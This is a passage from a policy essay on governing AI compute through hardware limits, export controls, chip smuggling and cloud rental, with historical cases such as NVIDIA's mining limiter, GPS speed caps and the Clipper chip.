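These are good answers to the complaint that the world is uncertain, but weaker answers to the complaint that harm is undefined. Engineers can define and measure "too hot", but they have no comparable measure of whether a list of security flaws will do more good than harm. A cautious verifier would therefore have to treat the list as harmful and refuse it to the software company as well as the criminal. One critic asked the framework's defenders how they would write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting human psychology. Another called it "risible" to claim that anyone could specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. That goes too far, since people regularly verify memory safety, which is a non-trivial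 property.

AI should make such verification much easier. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two hardest steps in their plan were writing verifiable code and proving it correct, and they hoped AI would soon take over both. People had managed these steps for seL4, the core of a small operating system, but only with enormous effort. In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro pointed to AI systems that were rapidly getting better at writing proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Many were training on Lean's library of formal mathematics, which covers most of an undergraduate course.

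Better provers make Russell's type B machine more realistic for properties like the one in the list example. They should also help engineers verify the firmware that any hardware control relies on. But somebody still has to specify what to prove. Dickson expected AI to help more with proving than with specifying, and that still seems right. An AI model could draft a definition of "beneficial", but people would have to decide whether they agreed with it. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to leave that step to humans.

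### Wheels, cars and computers

The writer and activist Cory Doctorow (2011) reached a similar conclusion in *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk at a hackers' congress that asked why lawmakers so often misjudge computers. Lawmakers know that a car without a hands-free phone is still a car, so they can sensibly ban the phone. They also know that bank robbers drive away on wheels, but nobody asks for a wheel that works for everyone else. Doctorow thinks lawmakers see the computer as a car with removable features, such as a spreadsheet or a copying program, when it is much more like a wheel.

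A general-purpose computer can imitate any other, so if a manufacturer blocks one program, a user can write another that does the same job, or run the blocked program inside an emulator, software that imitates a different machine. According to Doctorow, nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones we dislike. The closest thing available is a general-purpose computer with extra software that watches the owner and interferes, and he compares that software to spyware.

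His argument is strongest against the idea that a restriction can remove bad uses and leave everything else alone, but it doesn't show that restrictions never work. Much of his evidence comes from copy protection, where one skilled person could break a lock and share the method with everyone. Some workarounds for AI chips would spread in the same way, but the chips themselves can't be copied and shared. Emulation is also slower, which matters more for training a large model than for playing a song. And a chip that only runs approved programs isn't a general-purpose computer, as long as none of those programs is itself general.

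That last condition is hard to meet. Most AI researchers use Python, which relies on an interpreter, a program that carries out whatever instructions the user types. Approving the interpreter means approving every program anyone can write in Python. Chatbots pose a milder version of the same problem because they accept instructions in plain English.

### Rules about things a chip can measure

Most practical proposals use a proxy rule, which is based on something measurable, instead of judging directly whether a computation is beneficial. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing such rules. Some would require new hardware, such as a second processor that checks the chip's work, while others use records that cloud companies already keep.

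The best-known proxy is the amount of compute used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". An A100 running at its top speed would need about a thousand years to do that much arithmetic, and 10,000 of them would need about 37 days. A model above the threshold is still legal, but its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

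The number is a reasonable way to find the few companies whose models deserve a closer look, because more training compute has tended to produce more capable models. It is less useful for judging what a model will do. Ansari lists four ways to stay below the line and still end up with a powerful system:

- fine-tune an existing model, which means giving it a little extra training
- transfer abilities from a larger model to a smaller one
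- enlarge a model after its initial training
- spend more computation when the model answers questions instead of when it learns

The threshold also stays fixed, while the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari, who reports that some researchers want to raise the threshold to 10^26. All of this relies on figures that developers report, since no government can measure them independently.

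Other proposals restrict where a chip is, who owns or rents it, how many chips can work together, what kind of workload they run, or which programs they accept. The table assumes that a chip or its supplier enforces each rule strictly, which is more than the AI Act does.

| Rule | A harmful use it allows | A harmless use it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Compute: no job above 10^25 FLOP | Fine-tuning a small open model to write scam emails | A very large climate simulation |
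| Place: only in approved countries | A fraudster renting a GPU in an approved country | A hospital elsewhere using AI to read X-rays |
| Owner: only vetted companies | A vetted company's employee making fake videos of a colleague | A new start-up, not yet vetted, studying crop disease |
| Cluster size: no more than a few hundred linked chips | One server running a finished model to break into computers | A national weather service linking thousands of chips |
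| Kind of workload: inference but no training | Using a finished model to design a toxin | Training a model to detect tumours |
| Approved program: only software on a list | Designing a toxin with an approved protein program | A student's new program for studying galaxies |

Each rule can still be useful. A country that wants to slow a rival's military research may accept that the rule also harms some of the rival's hospitals, and a limit on cluster size would make it harder to train the largest models in secret. But some of the proxies are becoming less reliable. One US proposal would have restricted chips to less than one gigabyte per second when they communicate outside an authorised group, but according to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. Customers can also get around vetting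 by dividing a large job among several cloud companies, none of which sees the whole job.

Governments could combine the rules, but a harmless job would then have to satisfy all six, so the student, the start-up and the weather service would still be blocked. A swindler who subscribes to an approved chatbot would still get through if a vetted company runs it on a few chips in an approved country.

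## Has hardware ever been made to refuse a use?

Manufacturers built products that block particular uses long before anyone proposed doing so for AI chips. Some of these limits have lasted for decades with little trouble, but owners got around others within weeks.

### NVIDIA's mining limiter

The closest precedent is NVIDIA's attempt in early 2021 to make its gaming cards less attractive to Ethereum miners. Miners' computers raced to guess the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and a correct guess earned new coins. A card's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second. *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) reported that a top-end RTX 3090 could earn about $15 a day and that professional miners bought cards by the pallet, which left fewer for gamers.

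NVIDIA put a limiter on its next card, the RTX 3060, which went on sale on 25 February 2021. According to NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, the driver would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by about half. The company did not object to mining itself, and launched a separate line of mining processors at the same time. The Block's *Nvidia weakens potential hash rate from GeForce chips to discourage miners* (2021) put NVIDIA's mining-specific sales for the first quarter at $150 million.

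NVIDIA promised a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, and said that owners could not restore full speed by going back to an older driver, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked via beta driver*. Within three weeks of the launch, NVIDIA accidentally published a driver for developers that lacked much of the limiting code. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, pointed out that the cards accepted this driver because NVIDIA had signed it. The signature check worked, but it couldn't detect that NVIDIA had released the driver by mistake. NVIDIA withdrew the driver but couldn't recall the existing copies.

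NVIDIA tried again in May with newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. It labeled the boxes "Lite Hash Rate" so that buyers would know what they were getting, NVIDIA's Wuebbling explained in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Cards that people already owned kept their full speed. The new cards also had a form of protection against switching back to older drivers without the limiter, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*.

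Miners found ways around the limit anyway. One mining program got the cards back to about 70 percent of full speed. In May 2022 the software company NiceHash announced that it could fully unlock some of them, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022). In tests for Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, the new software raised an RTX 3080 Ti from 77 million guesses per second to almost 110 million. It failed only on two newer models, which had a later version of the limiter. The limit had therefore lasted about 15 months, and for most of that time miners could bypass much of it.

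Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022. A month later NVIDIA removed its hashrate limiter in a routine driver update, apparently without mentioning it in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022).

The limiter had little effect on most legitimate users, because it did not slow games. It made some errors in both directions. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) notes that the limiter also slowed mining of Ethereum Classic, a much smaller currency with a nearly identical algorithm, while miners of some other coins could work at full speed. It is hard to tell whether the limiter got more cards to gamers, because mining profits fell in 2022 along with card prices.

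### Receivers that stop at missile speeds

Satellite-navigation receivers have a much older limit. A receiver works out its position from the signals of satellites such as GPS, and the same signals can guide a missile or a car. The Missile Technology Control Regime is an agreement among 35 countries to restrict trade in missile technology. Its control list (MTCR, 2024) covers receivers for airborne use that can navigate at more than 600 metres per second, roughly twice the speed of sound at airliner cruising height. According to *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment* (Kim, 2022), the United States applies this rule to civilian receivers through its own export list and puts typical commercial GPS units in a less restricted category.

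Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to build the limit in. Trimble, an American manufacturer, states in its *Legal information* notice that several of its receivers stop giving results above 600 metres per second or above an altitude of 18,000 metres, and keep resetting until they are back within those limits.

This limit relies on information that is unusually hard to hide. A receiver has to calculate its speed and altitude to be useful, so the owner can't easily disguise them without spoiling the navigation. NVIDIA's driver, by contrast, had to recognise a program whose author could rewrite it to avoid detection.

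The limits built into some receivers no longer match the law. Until 2014 the United States treated a receiver as a munition if it could navigate above 60,000 feet (about 18,000 metres) and at 1,000 knots (about 514 metres per second) or more. Inside GNSS's *U.S. Eases Export Regulations for GPS Receivers* describes the reform that dropped this category and added the 600-metres-per-second rule, which has no altitude threshold. Yet Trimble's receivers still have an altitude limit, and another version of Trimble's notice still gives the speed as 1,000 knots. The old category also required both conditions, whereas Trimble's limit applies when either is met, so a weather balloon drifting at 30,000 metres would trigger it. Other manufacturers allow higher altitudes. *ZED-F9K*, the manual for a receiver from the Swiss company u-blox, lists an airborne mode that works up to 80,000 metres and 500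 metres per second.

Limits on GPS receivers mostly burden satellite builders, because a satellite in low orbit travels at more than 7,000 metres per second. Students at Southampton needed the Canadian government's approval before their supplier could remove a 500-metre limit from the receiver for their small satellite. The University of Southampton's *GPS receiver arrived* describes the bureaucracy as "not too bad in the end". The manufacturer can sometimes lift the limit with just a firmware update, as happened with an off-the-shelf receiver that flew on the CanX-2 satellite in 2008.

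The speed limit on GPS receivers has been in use since the early 1990s, but a skilled engineer can build a receiver without it because the civilian GPS signal is public. Many weapons are also too slow for the limit to affect them. In Kyiv, a Ukrainian specialist opened a captured Russian Orlan-10 drone for CBS News and removed a module with a u-blox chip. The Orlan-10 is a propeller aircraft that flies far below 500 metres per second, so the limit had no effect on it. u-blox had banned the use of its products in weapons since 2002, but that policy had no effect either. u-blox (2023) suggests that someone may have bought the parts before sanctions, smuggled them or taken them out of other products. Billions of satellite-navigation receivers exist worldwide, including in e-scooters.

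### Copiers that recognise money

Colour copiers and home computers made it much easier to counterfeit banknotes. In May 2000 the governors of the G10 central banks authorised work on a system to stop this, according to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), which developed it. The group gave the detection code to the imaging industry free of charge, and manufacturers adopted it voluntarily. GCN (2004), a magazine about government technology, reported that the code first appeared in Adobe's Photoshop CS in October 2003, where it stopped people from opening pictures of currency. Confidentiality agreements kept the Federal Reserve from saying how many other companies used it. Adobe received the code without an explanation of how it worked.

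Many copiers also look for a pattern of five small rings that central banks print on their notes. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, noticed the pattern in 2002 while experimenting with a colour copier.

Central banks design the banknotes they want to protect from copying, so they can print a mark on every new note and give manufacturers a detector for it. AI chips have no equivalent mark to detect, because people designing a toxin won't label their files.

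Even with this advantage, the detector can recognise a banknote but can't tell whether someone is forging it. CBCDG's *Banknotes & Counterfeit Deterrence* acknowledges that some countries allow limited use of banknote images, and graphic designers complained that Photoshop interfered with lawful work. Users soon found ways around the check, and other programs opened the same pictures. Still, the system has been in use for more than 20 years, and CBCDG now has 36 members. Photoshop's check could not stop a professional counterfeiter with a printing press, but the system mainly has to discourage people who might try a copier on impulse.

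### Consoles and signed games

Game consoles run only software that the manufacturer has signed. Manufacturers often sell consoles for little or no profit and earn their money from games, so they want to block copied games and collect a fee from every publisher.

Sony's PlayStation 3, released in 2006, originally let owners install Linux, a general-purpose operating system, alongside the games. Researchers used this option because it was a cheap way to get a fast processor, and the US Air Force linked about 1,700 of the consoles into a supercomputer. In April 2010 Sony removed the option through a firmware update, citing security. Owners who declined the update lost access to online games. Some owners sued, and Sony eventually settled.

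That December, a group of hackers showed that Sony had made a mistake in producing its signatures, and owners were soon running unsigned programs again. The protection had lasted about four years. Microsoft's Xbox One, released in 2013, kept pirated games out for more than a decade. Its developer mode, which let owners run their own programs, probably helped by giving hobbyists one less reason to attack the machine.

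### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let police with a warrant decrypt them. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. During a call, the chip sent a short block of data that would let the agencies recover the key for that conversation. The chip at the other end checked this block and refused to decrypt the call if the block was missing or invalid.

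In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could pass this check with a block that was useless to the police. The chip already had other problems. The National Security Agency had designed the encryption method and kept it secret, so outsiders couldn't examine it properly. Buyers also had little reason to pay for a telephone the government held a key to when anyone with a computer could get free encryption software. Few people outside the government bought Clipper telephones, and the government had abandoned the plan by 1996. People have raised similar objections to government access in the debate over AI chips.

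### What made a limit last

| Product | What it blocked | Did owners gain by breaking the limit? | Could they get a product without it? | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA gaming cards | One mining algorithm and close relatives | Yes, a few dollars a day per card | Yes, including older cards and rival brands | About 15 months, with early failures |
| Navigation receivers | High speed, and often high altitude | Very few did | Yes, with approval or enough skill | Since the early 1990s |
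| Copiers and image software | Pictures of protected banknotes | Few did | Yes, other software | More than 20 years, though easy to avoid |
| PlayStation 3 | Every unsigned program | Yes, free games and their own software | For general computing, but not for its games | About four years |
| Clipper chip | Encrypted calls that police could not open | Yes, more privacy | Yes, free software | About a year |

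A narrow rule spares other users, but it doesn't necessarily last longer than a broad one. NVIDIA's limiter targeted little more than one algorithm and failed sooner than Sony's ban on all unsigned programs. The owner's motive to break the rule seems to matter more. Speed limits on receivers last largely because drivers, hikers and surveyors never travel at 600 metres per second. But an unlocked RTX 3060 could make about $5 a day in March 2021, by Smith's estimate, so thousands of miners had a reason to look for a way around the limiter or pay someone who had found one. The Clipper chip shows that an unrestricted alternative can make a limit irrelevant even if nobody breaks it.

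By these standards, AI chips are a difficult case. Data-centre GPUs are far more valuable than gaming cards, and a company that wants to train a forbidden model could gain much more from bypassing a limit than a miner could. The banned use would also probably be broader than one algorithm. The small number of suppliers helps, but the many chips already in data centres would lack the new limit, just as older gaming cards did.

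A rule for AI chips might work better if it were modelled on the navigation receivers rather than the mining limiter. It would restrict something the chip has to control anyway, such as the speed of its links to other chips, instead of trying to recognise a program. The Orlan-10 shows a weakness of this approach, since people can do a lot of harm while staying well below the threshold.

The comparison has serious weaknesses. Five well-known products are a small sample, and people tend to remember limits that failed publicly. NVIDIA's limiter was a commercial measure with no law behind it, and the company also profited from miners. Console owners and small miners worked at home, where nobody could inspect their machines, and could download a workaround someone else had found. A large cloud company has contracts, auditors and a supplier it depends on, so it might obey a limit it could technically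 break. Smugglers and governments would be less cautious, and they could pay for physical attacks on the chips that wouldn't be worthwhile for a $300 console.

A limit may not have to last forever. NVIDIA's limit had to last only until Ethereum gave up mining, but it failed about four months before that.

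## What do export and supply-chain controls constrain?

Export controls restrict who may receive a chip without changing the chip itself. The United States has relied on them since October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, began requiring licences to send advanced AI chips to China. BIS judges some applications case by case and others under a "presumption of denial", which means the applicant should expect a refusal. Sales within the United States need no export licence, so these rules don't stop a buyer there from using the chips for fraud.

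### How the rules pick out a chip

A list of product names would go out of date every time a company launched a new chip, so BIS sets performance thresholds instead. The most important measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

```
TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers
```

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the highest speed its manufacturer advertises, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints the control-list entry that covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. In its example, a chip reaches that threshold with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip's TPP differs between number formats, the highest one counts.

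An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. (Advertisements often give twice that, assuming the chip can skip some zeros in the grids, but the rule doesn't count this shortcut.) An H20, which NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market, performs 148 trillion.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second, in trillions | TPP | Compared with 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 148 | 2,368 | About half |
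| NVIDIA A100 | 312 | 4,992 | Just above |
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.3 times |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 4.4 times |
| NVIDIA B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 7.5 times |

BIS also covers some chips with a TPP below 4,800 if they have a high "performance density", which is the TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. Otherwise a buyer could get around the main limit with a larger number of small, efficient chips. These extra limits apply to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2, and to chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6. The H20 narrowly avoids the first limit because its density is about 2.9, on a die of about 814 square millimetres, and the second because its TPP is 2,368.

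NVIDIA had done something similar under the 2022 rule, which also considered how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. It sold Chinese customers the H800, an H100 with slower links. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that test with simpler thresholds, and NVIDIA responded with the H20. In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence for the H20 too, then agreed that summer to grant licences.

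TPP also leaves out memory bandwidth, which can matter more than arithmetic speed when running a trained model. The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100. BIS has partly filled this gap by adding high-bandwidth memory to the control list as a separate component and, in a January 2026 policy, limiting the memory bandwidth of whole chips.

### Buyers, uses and chips made abroad

Other rules depend on the buyer. BIS keeps a list of companies that need a licence for goods other customers can buy freely, and it restricts sales for military and weapons purposes. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) explains that the licence requirement for AI chips also applies to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, wherever they operate. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia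 therefore needs a licence, as does its parent in Shanghai.

That rule dates from November 2023, but for about a year companies were unsure whether it still applied. In January 2025, the Biden administration incorporated part of it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader system of worldwide licences. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new system's requirements. In June 2026, BIS confirmed that the older rule still applied. A related rule, which would extend the controls on listed companies to their affiliates, is on hold until 10 January 2027, according to PRIA's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*.

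TSMC makes the H100 in Taiwan, so a chip could go from the factory to a Chinese customer without entering the United States. The US can still restrict that sale through the foreign direct product rule, under which US export controls can apply to a product made abroad if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. Advanced chip factories all depend on American equipment, so the rule covers nearly every chip that matters for AI.

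The 2025 control-list entry requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip. The customer's word is not enough to overturn that presumption. An approved chip designer can vouch for the chip's performance, or the foundry or an approved packaging company can show that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has about 80 billion). It may estimate the count by multiplying the silicon's area by its transistor density. The transistor count is a strong check because it relies on something the foundry knows first-hand, but it only establishes how powerful the chip is likely to be. BIS (2026) has given designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval.

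### The machines that make chips

A country that can't buy AI chips may try to make them, so the United States also restricts chipmaking equipment. The best-known machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. ASML has never delivered its most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, to China. But it has sold China many immersion machines, an older type that uses deep ultraviolet light and sharpens the image by passing the light through a thin layer of water.

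Chipmaking machines need engineers and spare parts, so governments keep some influence after a sale. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required "U.S. persons", including American citizens and companies, to get a licence before supporting the development or production of certain chips in China. The MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, would go further. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026), the bill as proposed targeted immersion machines and support for those already in China, and gave allies 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they refused, the United States could impose controls on their products by itself. Dutch politicians object that the Netherlands should decide on its own exports.

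These controls are even less directly tied to how a chip is used than the TPP threshold is. An immersion lithography machine prints circuits for AI accelerators, phones and cars, so restricting the machine affects all three.

### H200s with conditions

In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy for some chips well above the 4,800 TPP threshold. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200, which is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for customers in China and Macau. Other chips already on sale in the United States qualify if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, but NVIDIA's Blackwell chips do not.

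The exporter has to meet nine conditions, several of which concern quantity and performance. For each product, the total TPP sent to China and Macau can't exceed half of what has gone to customers in the United States, and the sales must not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must also review every shipment, though it can test a sample. Sending the chips to the laboratory is also meant to let the government collect a 25 percent tariff when they enter the country, as Tang and Tran explain in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank.

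The remaining conditions mostly concern users and uses:

- The chips must not be for military purposes, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons.
- The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.
- A cloud company must not pass on the parameters of a model trained on the chips to users that the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
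- A cloud company must not give military or other barred users remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

These rules restrict what people do with chips unusually directly, and they extend to the models that the chips produce. BIS will also find these conditions the hardest to check. The laboratory can measure a chip's speed before export, but it cannot test whether the buyer will design a missile. The rule commits BIS to routinely checking the exporter's statements by "any methods it deems appropriate", but does not specify them.

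Checks inside China would be difficult in any case. Tang and Tran point out that a buyer can move chips after they arrive, that a shell company can hide the real customer, and that China deliberately mixes its civilian and military research. The condition on model parameters may be the hardest to check, since someone can copy the parameters without moving any hardware.

Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, more than twice as many comparable chips as China's factories were expected to produce in 2026.

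### The defence bill

Congress is close to tightening the rules again through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets Pentagon policy. The House passed its version on 22 July 2026 by 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats opposed the bill over the war in Iran, as Lee reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026), so the vote is a poor measure of support for chip controls. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December.

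On 9 December, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. Both chambers still had to approve the negotiated text before it could go to the president.

The text includes three bills on chips. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, the Chip Security Act would require companies to track theirs, and the MATCH Act deals with chipmaking machines. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026), Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters quote an early reading by Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden. According to McGuire, the package would:

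- ban exports of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months
- make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips
- stop exports to China of several advanced chipmaking tools that use US technology and that companies can still sell there, although negotiators have softened the original MATCH Act

The H200 belongs to the generation before Blackwell, so a ban on Blackwell alone would leave the January policy in place. Congress might also use its new power against H200 sales, but that would take a separate decision.

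The package has powerful opponents. NVIDIA, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the 2025 defence bill. When news broke in July 2026 that the three bills would be added to this year's defence bill, China's embassy in Washington warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). But the bills gained support in December after a Senate hearing on how NVIDIA's chips had reached China.

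### How many chips get through?

The witness at that hearing, on 3 December 2026, was NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who told the senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled". In May 2025 he had said that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes. Caro (2026) contrasts the two statements in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, an opinion piece for Fortune. He also shows how little one can learn about a chip's location from a sales record. In the 2025 fiscal year, NVIDIA attributed 18 percent of its revenue to customers billed in Singapore, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent. Centralised billing is legal and common, so the gap does not prove smuggling.

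One estimate is that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, about twice the number of GPUs in the Colossus 1 data centre. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, discusses the figure with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Indictments and news investigations have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum for the total. Researchers have to estimate the undetected smuggling.

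The estimated total depends heavily on the guess about how much smuggling investigators have found. Suppose, for illustration, that the known schemes moved 50,000 chips. The total would be 100,000 if investigators have found half of all smuggling, and 500,000 if they have found a tenth. Feldgoise uses the same range, from 50 to 90 percent hidden, to explain why the estimates are so uncertain.

C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, took a narrower approach and looked for individual chips in documents. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, combined Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and company registers, and traced three routes:

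- Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips for $1.7 million. The chips came as part of larger contracts, through companies without proper credentials, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.
- Between 2023 and 2025, 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.
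- Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware from 2022 to 2025. Its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

The universities paid about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the 50 shipments would contain about 450 chips, so the first two routes together account for roughly 500, or about 0.1% of the larger estimate of 450,000. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the problem because they include only chips that the records mention explicitly. This is plausible because smugglers rarely describe their cargo accurately. But the gap also shows that much of the larger estimate is inferred.

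Megaspeed could matter far more than the other two routes. By the same rough calculation, $4.6 billion would buy about 150,000 chips, or fewer if much of the money went to other hardware. The Business Times reports that a federal indictment alleges the company helped divert NVIDIA technology to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and its import figures don't show how many chips left the data centres they were meant for.

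In an earlier prosecution, the Justice Department announced in December 2025 that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Workers had replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of an invented company. On the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would allow NVIDIA to sell H200s to approved customers in China. The smuggled H200s differed from the ones he planned to approve only in lacking a licence.

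BIS uses trade records, intelligence, industry tips and inspections abroad to detect chip diversion. Feldgoise says that nobody should expect it to stop all smuggling, and that the realistic goal is to break up the large rings. That goal is reasonable for a policy that limits a country's total compute, because a few thousand smuggled chips would hardly affect the total. But someone could still do serious harm with those chips by using them to run a trained model for a cyberattack.

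### Renting a chip that never moves

A restricted user may be able to rent chips through the cloud instead of smuggling them. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia lawfully buys 10,000 H100s. An engineer in Shanghai opens an account, uploads a program and downloads the trained model a month later. The chips stay in their approved building, so customs officers would have no shipment to stop.

Tang and Tran describe cloud access as "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the best chips. Some customers linked to China have reportedly hidden their identity behind intermediaries. Renting is otherwise easier to police than smuggling, because a cloud company measures every customer's usage for billing and can close an account immediately, while smuggled chips are hard to recover.

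The US House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would make clear that export law covers cloud computing. The licence requirement that McGuire describes in the defence bill would serve a similar purpose. Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted thought that limits on access to data centres abroad were "quite doable", because BIS can attach them as conditions when it licenses the chips. Limiting access to data centres inside the United States is legally harder, since their chips never leave the country.

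Regulators would probably not want to review every small rental, so many proposals apply only above a certain amount of compute. Customers can stay below such a threshold by splitting a job, just as they can to get around vetting. Catching a sensitive job split across ten clusters requires a threshold about ten times lower, which would cover more universities and start-ups. Cloud companies might also have to compare payment details, login times and patterns of use to recognise ten accounts as one customer. Some of the experts thought the threshold could still stay well above ordinary research, because training a leading model takes so much more compute.

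Rules on selling chips and rules on renting them also affect each other. If Chinese companies can buy H200s, they may rent less from American providers. If renting becomes difficult while the best chips remain banned, smuggling becomes more attractive, and some customers will move to cloud companies outside American control.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

The evidence that the controls limit China's compute is fairly good. Chinese companies press for permission to buy foreign chips, which would make little sense if domestic chips were as good and as plentiful. People also take legal risks to smuggle NVIDIA hardware on a large scale, which suggests the same thing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail, but accepts that they restrict Chinese companies' computing resources.

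It is harder to show that less compute has meant much worse AI. Chatham House, a British think tank, points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released highly competitive models at a far lower price than its American rivals. It credits better use of memory and synthetic data rather than access to the most advanced chips. But DeepSeek trained its best-known early models on the H800, a chip NVIDIA designed to comply with the 2022 rule. Its success shows that skilled engineers can do a lot with slightly restricted hardware, but not how well they would have done under a stricter rule, or how much better their models would have been without any rule.

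The effect of export controls on Chinese AI is hard to measure because no one can observe how it would have developed if China could buy as many chips as it wanted. Chip smuggling and rental make this even harder. If a Chinese model does well, the controls may not have mattered, or its developer may have got around them.

Critics also argue that the controls speed up China's efforts to replace American technology. ASML says that blocking its machines would make Chinese toolmakers develop faster, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML*, 2026). ASML has an interest in saying so, since China provides about 20 percent of its sales this year. But the claim is plausible, because a Chinese chip designer that can't buy from NVIDIA's supply chain has a strong reason to help a domestic supplier improve, and so does a government that fears further restrictions.

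The H200 policy offers a rough test of this argument. If the controls were the main reason for China's push towards domestic chips, relaxing them should have weakened that push. Tang and Tran found no sign of this in the first weeks. Beijing reportedly approved imports selectively and in some cases made companies buy domestic chips as well, in a ratio of 70 to 30. China already wanted to depend less on American technology, and may use the H200 only until its own factories catch up. The evidence covers only a few weeks, but it suggests that selling China more chips would not keep it dependent on them.

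The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers and raised their costs since 2022, while also giving their domestic suppliers a protected market. Which effect will matter more depends partly on how quickly Chinese factories can produce good chips in large numbers, which is why the fight over ASML's machines is so intense.

Even if export controls slow a country's AI development, they do not ensure that it uses the chips it has for beneficial AI. The rules leave most decisions about which projects get scarce chips to the people who hold them, and a government that values military research may put it ahead of hospitals. The conditions on H200 exports are meant to prevent this, but they depend on exporters and customers reporting honestly from places where American inspectors have little access.

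## How can a chip's location be checked, and what does that show?

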